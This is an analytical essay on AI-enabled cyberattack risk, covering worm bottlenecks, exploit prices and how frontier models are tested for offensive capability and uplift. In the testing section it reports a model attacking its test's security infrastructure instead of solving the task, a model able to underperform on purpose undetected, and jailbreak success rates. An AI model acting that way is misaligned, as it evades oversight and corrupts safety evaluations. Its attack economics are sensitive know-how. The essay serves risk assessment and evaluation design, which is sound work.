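To see how unusual 2017 was, Halstead and Righetti use a dataset that the researcher Tom Johansmeyer published in 2024. It covers cyberattacks from 1998 to 2023 that hit a significant number of companies and that at least one public source blamed for more than $800 million in damage. Seventeen of the attacks were worms. Fifteen of those appeared between 1999 and 2008. The only two in the next 15 years were WannaCry and NotPetya, which both appeared within three months of a public leak of elite exploits.

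The damage figures are unreliable. Many come from consultancies and news sites that gave no method, and some may have had a reason to exaggerate. Halstead and Righetti don't trust the amounts, but they think the decline in worms is real. They have independent evidence that many of the early worms infected huge numbers of machines, and that software companies then made worms harder to write.

The decline could also mean that fewer people wanted to release a worm. The criminals behind Conficker, the last major worm before the gap, infected about 10 million machines in 2008 but hardly used them because the worm had attracted so much attention. A criminal with an elite exploit might well have found a better use for it. Ransomware groups can negotiate with a few rich victims instead of thousands of poor ones. North Korea's WannaCry worm brought in only about $250,000 in ransom payments, while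 the country's attack on Bangladesh's central bank brought in $81 million.

This makes the quiet years weak evidence about attackers' ability. The leak is more informative because it suddenly expanded what attackers could do, while probably barely changing their motives. But it is only one event, and the two worms that followed it are not independent of each other.

The older worms also show that the exploit hasn't always been the bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti count only three of the 15 early worms as using an elite exploit. Most spread by email and needed people to open an attachment. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate by Calleja and colleagues (2018) that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks to write. Elite exploits became important because the easier ways of spreading a worm became less effective after email providers began to filter out malicious messages and Microsoft made automatic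 updates the default.

The rest of the job may have become harder too. In the same study, the average effort to develop a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018.

### Prices for exploits and payloads

Attackers can buy some of the parts of a worm, and Halstead and Righetti compare what they cost.

| What the buyer gets | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| A powerful zero-click exploit for one type of device, bought by the software's maker as a "bug bounty" | $100,000–$1 million |
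| An elite exploit, bought by a broker who sells to governments | $1 million–$7 million |
| Use of commercial spyware that relies on such exploits, per infected device | $100,000–$800,000 |
| A payload comparable to the ones in WannaCry and NotPetya | $1,000 |

An elite exploit therefore costs at least a thousand times as much as a payload. Halstead and Righetti argue that if individual hackers could write elite exploits, tens of thousands of potential sellers would enter the market and the price would collapse. Governments also pay these prices, which suggests that even some governments find it hard to write their own exploits.

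The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, though. A ransomware author can sell the same payload many times, while an exploit can usually be sold only once because the flaw may get patched as soon as someone uses it. If 500 criminals each paid $1,000 for the payload, its author would make $500,000. That is within the range of $182,000 to $910,000 that Halstead and Righetti estimate EternalBlue cost to develop, assuming that one to five NSA employees worked on it for a year.

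Buyers can't easily check that an exploit works before paying for it, so even a good one may sell for less than it is worth to them. Exploit prices have risen faster than inflation. One broker's highest offer went from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. This may mean that exploits have become harder to write, or that buyers can do more with them.

The prices show that an attacker doesn't need to know how to write a payload. The other software in the two worms was free, apart from the exploits. The skilled work of making all the parts function together was harder to buy, and the price list doesn't include it.

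Records of real attacks also suggest that elite exploits are rare. In a Google database of zero-days that attackers had used, Halstead and Righetti found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. The developers were the United States and its allies, commercial spyware companies, and one independent researcher who has won several hacking competitions. The count is preliminary, because Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to analyse the database and nobody else has checked the results. It could also be too low, since the best exploits may stay secret for years. Still, if ordinary criminals were using elite exploits, someone would probably have noticed.

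### Why a free exploit was not enough

After 14 April 2017, anyone could download EternalBlue. Individual hackers far outnumber states, and individuals had released many of the early worms. Yet the only attackers who produced anything comparable to WannaCry were two states with professional hacking teams.

Halstead and Righetti accept that this counts against a simple version of their hypothesis. If the exploit had been the only serious obstacle, at least one individual should have built a destructive worm. But those individuals had little time. Microsoft had released the patch a month before the leak, and Halstead and Righetti think a worm would have worked well for only about three months afterwards. A hacker who needed six months would have finished too late. The failure of individuals in 2017 therefore doesn't show what they could do with a year, or with an exploit for an unpatched flaw.

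Even North Korea's hackers struggled when they built WannaCry. The worm could not match ransom payments to the computers they were for, and it contained a kill switch, which the security researcher Marcus Hutchins triggered after about seven hours by registering a web address for a small fee. Hutchins has suggested that WannaCry escaped before it was ready, in which case the mistakes are weaker evidence of its developers' ability. Russia's NotPetya was much better tested. But if a state's hackers could make this many mistakes with a free exploit, an amateur would probably make more.

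Halstead and Righetti's own estimates take account of this. They consider an attacker who has a free elite exploit and a year to build the rest of the worm. They give a skilled individual (TA2) an 8% chance of being able to do it, a group of ten professionals (TA3) a 33% chance, and states close to 100%. They have low confidence in the first two figures, which mostly follow the answers to their survey.

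So the bottleneck depends on the attacker. For a state like North Korea, the exploit is almost the entire technical problem. A skilled individual would struggle with both the exploit and the rest of the worm. According to the same estimates, such a person has about a 0.1% chance of being able to write an elite exploit today. An AI model that solved only this problem would raise their chance of being able to build the whole worm from almost zero to 8%, so they would still probably fail.

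Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a class is equally capable, so the 8% is the chance that skilled individuals in general could do the work, not the share of them who could. If it were the share, 800 out of 10,000 such people would need only an exploit.

Halstead and Righetti expect that a model good enough to write elite exploits would also help with the rest of the worm, because both tasks depend on general coding ability. This is plausible, and it matters because the rest of the work is a large barrier for individuals. But related skills don't always improve together. AI models were good at finding flaws well before they were good at exploiting them, even though both tasks depend on coding ability. A developer would therefore need to test separately whether a model helps with the other steps.

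### How much work a free exploit saves

According to public reporting, the NSA's analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. The number of analysts wasn't reported, so Halstead and Righetti consider teams of one, three and five. For the rest of WannaCry, they assume that one to five people worked for three to five months. American prosecutors have charged three North Koreans over WannaCry, though others may have been involved.

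Halstead and Righetti don't combine these figures. The calculation below uses their assumptions, but the totals and reductions are not from their study.

| Assumptions | Exploit (person-months) | Everything else (person-months) | Total | Reduction in work if the exploit is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 36 | 12 | 48 | 4-fold |
| Easy exploit, difficult worm | 12 | 25 | 37 | 1.5-fold |
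| Difficult exploit, easy worm | 60 | 3 | 63 | 21-fold |

With the middle values, writing the exploit is three-quarters of the work. As the hypothesis predicts, an AI model that wrote it instantly would cut the total from 48 person-months to 12, while a model that did everything else instantly would cut it only to 36.

The hypothesis is wrong in the second row, where the rest of the worm takes about twice as much work as the exploit. The public evidence doesn't rule this out. The result depends mainly on guesses about how many people worked on each part.

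The table may also understate the work behind an elite exploit today. EternalBlue was enough by itself, whereas attackers now usually need to chain three or four exploits to get the same result. The one-year figure also covers only a search that succeeded, and the NSA's analysts may have spent other years looking for similar flaws and finding nothing.

A bigger problem is that person-months don't measure how rare a skill is. Suppose one hacker in 1,000 can write an elite exploit, one in ten can do everything else, and those who can write the exploit can also do the rest. If the two jobs take equally long, giving hackers the exploit only halves the work. But it increases the share of hackers who can build the worm a hundredfold, from one in 1,000 to one in ten. More time would not help most hackers who can't write the exploit, since an average programmer could spend ten years on one and never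 finish it.

A fourfold saving in work would not explain why worms almost disappeared, so the case for the bottleneck depends more on how few people can write these exploits than on how long the exploits take to write. The prices and the short list of known developers are better evidence for the bottleneck than the hours of work.

### Whether a destructive worm needs an elite exploit

Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits the "primary bottleneck" for worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. They are less sure that every destructive worm needs one. Experts who reviewed their work suggested three alternatives: combining many weaker exploits, relying on some action from users, and using AI to adapt the worm after its release.

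An attacker could also combine several weaker exploits, none of which is elite. Five that each work on a different 3 million systems would reach 15 million in total. Each would be easier to find than an elite exploit, but the attacker would need to find five of them, and the rest of the worm would be harder to build because all five would have to work in one program. This is another reason to measure the two kinds of skill separately.

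Worms that need users to take some action have already caused serious damage. Of the four worms in Johansmeyer's dataset that destroyed or encrypted data, two (ILOVEYOU and SirCam) spread by email without an elite exploit. Email filters are much better now, and Google claims to block more than 99.9% of spam. But in 2019 the insurer Lloyd's modelled a modern worm that reached companies through malicious emails and then spread inside their networks. It estimated global losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti doubt that a criminal group, the attacker in that scenario, could find the exploits it would need. But they use the scenario to set their own upper limit on damage, so they evidently don't think a worm must be zero-click to be catastrophic.

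In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto announced that they had built a prototype of an adaptive worm that uses AI. According to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), it spread across a test network without human help, and the researchers say that such a worm could target any known flaw. Scientific American reports that the team kept the prototype in an isolated virtual environment and that, unlike earlier worms, it doesn't rely on a single weakness. The researchers told the Canadian government about their results and edited their preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, to make it less useful to criminals.

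This challenges the idea that a worm needs one exploit that works almost everywhere. If a worm can choose a different known flaw for each machine, it may be able to spread widely with ordinary exploits. But a test network is much simpler than the internet, and people can patch known flaws. The prototype shows that such a worm is possible, but not that it could cause $1 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti studied only worms that can't rewrite themselves after release, so their estimates don't cover this kind of worm.

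### Where a threshold should sit

Some destructive worms don't need an elite exploit, so a model that can't write one could still increase the risk. If a developer sets its threshold at the point where a model helps moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit, worms could become easier to build before the developer gets a warning. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that worms without elite exploits may need their own thresholds, and that models might reach those thresholds sooner.

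It would be risky for a developer to set its threshold at the point where its model helps with both the exploit and the rest of the worm, even if most individuals couldn't build a worm if they were given an exploit. A state might need help only with the exploit, and someone who can't build a worm could still sell the exploit to a group that can, or use it for spying.

The definition could also make a warning come too late. Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos Preview produced a zero-click exploit that gave full remote control of machines running FreeBSD, an operating system that only a small fraction of servers use. Halstead and Righetti concluded that the exploit had three of the four features but worked on too few systems to be elite. A developer that recorded only whether its model had written an elite exploit would record the same "no" for this model as for one that had achieved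 nothing. Recording each feature separately would show how close the model had come.

The threshold should also cover flaws that already have a patch, since both worms in 2017 used such flaws. According to figures that Halstead and Righetti cite, Mythos Preview produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. These weren't necessarily elite exploits, but a model that could write an elite exploit that quickly would give attackers weeks to use it before most people had installed the patch. The attackers wouldn't need an exploit stolen from the NSA.

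## Testing how much AI helps with each step

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing AI models on five tasks that experts believe hold attackers back: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, escalating privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. It calls these tests bottleneck assessments. Testers can examine the first four tasks separately, but the fifth combines them into a whole attack, which testers usually run on a cyber range.

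Under the Forum's wording, a model has to do a task significantly better than the other resources an attacker could use. Published results often leave out that comparison. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's tests and safeguards, mostly compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as does Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. These comparisons show how fast the models are improving, but not what an attacker gains by using Astra instead of a search engine, a textbook or a program bought from another criminal.

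The Forum also counts both helping a person with a task and doing it alone. Most tests measure only what the model does alone.

### Methods and their faults

The easiest method is to ask the model questions about security and grade the answers. A high score shows that the model can recall what is in the textbooks, but an attacker could read those too, and the score doesn't show whether the model can apply what it recalls.

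Google DeepMind used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model looks for a hidden piece of text. A program can check the answer, so testers can run each task many times. But each task specifies what to look for, while a real attacker has to work out what is worth looking for.

These tasks are also becoming too easy. Cybench is a public set of 40 such tasks, and Anthropic runs 35 of them. According to *Cybench*, a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of single attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both reached 100%, even though Mythos Preview is far better at writing exploits. Evaluators call such a test saturated. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, for this reason.

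Harder tasks still separate some models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Benchmarks built from real flaws are closer to an attacker's work. Their main weakness is contamination, meaning that a model may have read about the flaws during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is built from 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different V8 flaw that was already public, and used it to run its own code.

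OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian technology site. Sol had scored 78.5% on the original test. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could also be harder. But the models looked much closer on the original test, where Astra's score was only 1.3 times Sol's, compared with 3.4 times on the new one.

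An exploit that a model memorized in training still works against a victim who never installed the patch. So a test score contaminated by memorized exploits can be a fair guide to attacks on unpatched systems, even if it doesn't reliably predict attacks on flaws that nobody has written about.

Scores also depend on the tools, prompts and number of attempts that testers give the model. The Forum notes that developers use different tools and prompts, which makes their results hard to compare. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out how a program functions without its source code, noze reports that Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four.

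Feedback from the grader can also help the model. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training AI models for security work, describes a model that repeatedly submitted guesses to an automatic grader and used the responses to guide its search. An attacker could do something similar with a copy of the target program, but could not do it safely on a victim's network.

Graders also make mistakes. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not always match a model's result to the right flaw, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI now has an AI agent check the results, which may fix those errors but introduce others.

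Models sometimes cheat on these tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes simulated tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard exploit task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do so without detection when testers pushed it to, though this isn't evidence that it did so in the cyber tests.

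Expert red-teaming avoids some of these problems. Security specialists choose their own targets, work with the model and follow up anything unexpected, so they may notice a skill that no benchmark covers. However, the result depends on who the specialists are, and another team can't repeat the work exactly a year later to see what has changed.

Only controlled trials measure uplift directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. These trials are slow and expensive, and the models tested may be out of date before the results appear.

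### Planning an attack

In most tests of planning, a model collects public information about a target or answers questions about known threats. Passing shows that the model can gather and organise this material, but not whether the plan would work on a real network or whether the attacker could have made it without AI. A criminal group that has run the same kind of attack many times needs little help with planning, while a beginner may not know where to start.

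The four public benchmarks that OpenAI used for Astra cover understanding programs, finding flaws and exploiting them. None is mainly about planning, perhaps partly because plans are hard to grade automatically, since a good plan can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. Longer simulated attacks do require planning, but when a model fails one, the score doesn't show whether the plan or the execution was at fault.

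### Discovering zero-days

CyberGym tests whether a model can find a flaw, which is the first half of producing a zero-day exploit. The model searches an unfamiliar open-source program for a flaw and writes an input that triggers it. *Feyospace-v1* lists scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. A pass shows that the model can navigate the code of real software. But the testers already know about the flaws, and the model doesn't have to exploit them.

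In newer models, exploiting flaws is still a separate skill from finding them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but substantially worse at exploiting them than Mythos 5, its strongest cyber model. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost equally good at finding flaws in one of Anthropic's tests, and the company says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

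The definition of success can change a result just as much. In Anthropic's test on flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview succeeded at least partly in 84% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 15.2%. *Firefox 147*, another page of the unofficial notes, also gives results without the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. Mythos Preview still had at least partial success in 85.2% of attempts, but it gained full code execution in only 4.4%. The 4.4% figure is better for estimating how many working exploits attackers could get from the model, while the 85.2% figure is more useful as an early warning.

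The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of individual skills. The figures in the first four rows come from noze, which notes that OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without production safeguards. The other figures come from Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro (183 flaws) | Find flaws in browser JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
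| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws (20 flaws) | Exploit V8 flaws published after training | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| SRE-Bench | Understand a program without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| FrontierCyber (226 tasks) | Reach a security goal on real software or hardware | 86 solved (38%) | 34 solved (15%) |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | Complete a short, well-defined task | 100% | 85% |
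| Atomic: network attack simulation | Complete a short, well-defined task | 100% | 94% |
| Atomic: evasion | Complete a short, well-defined task | 52% | 51% |

FrontierCyber comes closest to a test of zero-day discovery, because the testers use current products and plant no flaws in them. Some of its tasks require a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. Nobody could have looked these up, so the results partly show what the AI added, but they don't show how long a human expert would have needed. Irregular had also switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need another exploit to take over an ordinary user's computer.

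Irregular sorted the tasks by how difficult it expected them to be. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". Below that level, expected difficulty was a poor predictor of the models' success rates.

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI reports that in its own expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Neither company names its targets, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the model or just about what counts as hardened.

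### Developing complex malware

Tests of malicious code generation usually require a model to write code for one harmful behaviour. The Forum's examples include encrypting files, copying data out of a network and recording what someone types. A pass shows that the model can write that component and didn't refuse to, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can produce finished malware.

Many of these components are close to ordinary software. Backup programs, for example, also encrypt files. Much of the difficulty in writing ransomware is making the parts work together on computers the author has never seen. WannaCry's developers would have scored full marks on a test that covered only encryption code, despite the mistakes elsewhere in their worm.

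The result also depends on whether anyone runs the code. If the grader only reads it, a program that crashes immediately could pass. Running it on an isolated machine shows that it works there, but a victim's computer may have different software, stricter permissions or a security program that blocks it.

The last row of the table is the best recent evidence on avoiding detection. Astra improved on Sol in every other row but was no better at evasion. It solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short challenges at least once and never failed in the other two categories, so the two challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks. This result is based on a handful of tasks, and Irregular's summary doesn't define evasion, so the category may cover more than malware. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that is better at exploits also writes stealthier malware.

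Evasion is difficult to test well, partly because security companies constantly update their products. Malware that gets through today may fail next week, so beating an old detector is weak evidence of a model's ability. A model can also do far better when it has exact details of how the detector works, as Google DeepMind's earlier tests found. A useful result would therefore include which products the testers used, how recent they were and how much information the model had about them.

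How much a model helps also depends on what the attacker could already do. Halstead and Righetti say a payload like WannaCry's costs about $1,000. If a model writes one, a criminal with money saves only that amount, while someone with no money or no criminal contacts may gain much more.

A trial with the right comparison groups could distinguish these cases. Suppose two of 20 beginners manage to build a harmless stand-in for a piece of malware without AI, 12 of another 20 succeed with a model, and 11 of a third 20 succeed without AI when they are allowed to adapt published source code. The model then adds almost nothing to what is already on the internet, but testers who left out the third group would see a large uplift and greatly overstate the risk.

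Current evaluations cover malware development less than its complexity would suggest. None of OpenAI's four public benchmarks for Astra focuses mainly on it. Anthropic's five cyber capability evaluations for Opus 5 are ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, a test based on Firefox, and one based on OSS-Fuzz, a project for finding flaws in open-source software. Most of these test finding or exploiting flaws. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer simulated attacks, may involve some malware writing, but its score doesn't measure that skill separately.

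AI developers sometimes use general programming tests as a substitute for malware tests. According to the Forum, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all cited SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in ordinary software, in their reports on cyber capabilities. This is reasonable because most of the work of developing malware is normal programming, but the test can't show whether a model would agree to write malware or whether security software would catch the result.

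In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) also found far more research on discovering vulnerabilities than on developing malware. They suggested studying how well AI tools help people write ransomware. Criminal groups were reportedly already using the tools for this. A developer that wants to know how much its model helps malware authors still has to infer this from tests of other skills.

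### Escalating privileges

Escalating privileges can mean becoming the administrator of one computer or reaching other machines and accounts. A model may be good at only one of these, so a single score for privilege escalation can mislead.

OpenAI's specialists tested attacks on a single machine. Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and chained them together to go from an account with no special privileges to full control. This is strong evidence of technical ability, but it doesn't show how the attacker would get the first account or whether anyone would notice the attack.

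One example of movement between users comes from UK AISI's own computing environment, where a frontier model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The route took five separate steps and required no action from the victims. Finding it cost less than £150 in model use. The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is only one environment, and comparing the model with a hired human tester would make the uplift clearer. However, the low price suggests that attackers could afford to search many networks this way.

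Irregular's network attack simulations are no longer much use for tracking progress, because Astra succeeded every time and Sol almost every time. Harder versions would need more complicated networks, as well as people or software trying to stop the intruder.

### Testing before and after safeguards

The Forum says developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and a third time as close to release as possible. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do if they stole the model or got around its safeguards. Results with safeguards on are closer to what a normal customer can get. If a model refused half the tasks and the developer publishes only its low score, readers can't tell whether the score reflects a lack of ability or the refusals.

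Access can vary even for one model. *Path to Astra* reports results for Astra accessed through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for defensive security work, not for the default version. According to *Section 3* of the unofficial notes on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automatic filters did not block requests to that model because only trusted defenders could use it. Opus 5 has stricter limits and blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, according to SecurityWeek.

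Tests of safeguards often use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers should let an attacker make repeated attempts, because the chance of at least one success can grow with each try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, five attempts would give a 36% chance of at least one success. This isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring.

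### Trials with human participants

Trials of cyber uplift are rare. The Forum's list of public evaluations, which it says is incomplete, includes only two uplift studies, both from Meta in 2024.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for UK AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three chains of tasks covering network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. The researchers analysed novices separately from people with technical backgrounds.

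AI made no statistically significant difference on most measures. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

This doesn't show that the models gave no help. Suppose 20% of a group of 40 novices finish a chain without AI, and 38% of another 40 finish it with AI. The margin of error on that 18-point difference is about 20 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large. The harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because help from a model could have moved people from the first step to the second-to-last without changing how many finished.

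Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. For a beginner, help with getting started may therefore matter more than help with any particular technical step. Novices who completed a challenge also finished 2.2 times faster with AI, while technical participants finished 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because those who finished with AI may have been less skilled than those who finished without it.

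The trial tested models with their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI said a model had refused to answer them at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more. The trial also had no separate malware development task, so it does not fill the largest gap in the benchmarks.

Within months, newer systems had beaten these results. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands on a computer. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze.

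This second study had no novices and no control group, so it measures what the agent can do, not how much it helps people. But if simple prompts were enough, a beginner who could install the program would probably get similar results. The targets had no active defenders, who would make a real attack harder. In one case, a model built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. Real attackers could do this too, but testers need to reset their systems between runs to measure what each model can do by itself.

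Other studies have weaker designs. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained the most and less skilled teams did worse with AI, the opposite of the RAND trial's tentative result. But the teams using agents may have differed from the others in other ways, unless the organisers assigned the agents at random.

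*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who used AI during a 24-hour contest and recorded all their prompts. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice. Studies like these can help in designing a trial by showing where people get stuck or trust a wrong answer, but they can't measure how the same people would have done without AI.

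### Whether attackers would use the help

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that even an accurate capability test leaves out much of the risk. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark helps identify the hazard and gives partial evidence about its frequency. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which they are more likely to do if it cuts their costs, requires little skill, or helps them reach more victims or get past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

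Their main example is phishing. AI models can write fluent emails very cheaply, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Another count fell suddenly after March 2023, apparently because a service that gave away free web domains had shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers. They add that fluency may be the wrong thing to measure, because some scammers seem to write suspicious emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. The phishing counts can't show how many emails AI wrote, though, and they would look much the same if attackers were adopting AI slowly.

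In their case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested chatbots as assistants to an attacker. They wrote 100 specific technical requests based on ATT&CK, worded so that the purpose wasn't obvious, and ran them five times on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and gave correct answers 33% to 55% of the time. When the requests stated the malicious purpose, compliance fell to between 64% and 81%. On a separate set of openly criminal requests, it was 8% to 34%. A developer that tests its safeguards with blatant requests could therefore greatly overestimate how much they block.

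Despite those scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk moderate, because the chatbots sped up known techniques but did not let attackers reach many more victims, hide better or start without technical knowledge. This rating is a judgement, since they did not observe attackers or measure their costs. They also graded some answers by looking for expected words, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is phrased differently. None of the 100 requests came from Resource Development, the ATT&CK category that includes writing malware, so the case study provides little evidence about malware development.

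They asked other researchers to measure what attackers can do without AI and to include economic data. Murray and colleagues have since built models that combine benchmark scores with estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they attack and how much harm they do.

The best objection to Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so testing a broad range of them provides an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda answer that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities.

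Events since then have strengthened the reply. In 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that AI agents often needed custom software and great skill to set up. By April 2026, anyone who could install Claude Code had such an agent. Anthropic also reports that, among the people it found misusing its models for cyber operations, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of a year to 56% in the second. These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, and Anthropic devised the ratings itself.

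Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework can account for these changes, since it treats cheaper and easier tools as drivers of adoption. It would probably give today's agents a higher rating than "moderate". But an assessor who had used it in 2025 to decide which capabilities to test might have skipped RAND's harder challenges, which almost none of the participants could solve then, and so missed how quickly they became easy.

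## Testing whether AI can carry out a whole attack

GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate on Irregular's short network attack tasks and averaged 59% on the company's longer attack scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 94% and 27%. Judged by the short tasks alone, the two models would have seemed about equally capable.

### Why good steps don't guarantee a whole attack

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft about these scenarios, describes how models that do well on single tasks can fail when they have to combine them. Small mistakes build up, so a model that misjudges which part of a network it is in may spend its next several steps on the wrong machines. It also has to keep track of what it has learned, such as which password opens which computer. When there are several ways forward, it may pick one that leads nowhere. It may also have to recover from its own actions, such as crashing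 a program it needed. Short tasks usually end before these problems can arise.

Irregular's scenarios also test skills that the short network tasks don't. They are based on real incidents, and some require the model to deceive simulated employees or find login details in recordings of meetings. Part of the drop may therefore come from harder steps, not just from more of them. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol, so Astra could complete most of the scenarios, but not every time.

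Irregular says that single-task tests underestimate risk because they hide these failures. That seems backwards, since hiding a model's failures makes it look more capable than it is. But single-task tests can still underestimate an AI agent (a model that can run commands and respond to the results), because an agent that fails at a step may try again or find a way around it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

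UK AISI has built two cyber ranges to test whole attacks. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model starts with access to the network. In the results below, it could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on "The Last Ones".

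| Model | "The Last Ones": completed | "The Last Ones": average steps | "Cooling Tower": completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | About 22 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | — | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | — |
| Most capable US models, summer 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | — |

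The results for Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The completions for GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and GPT-5.5's average comes from The Decoder's description of a UK AISI chart. The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

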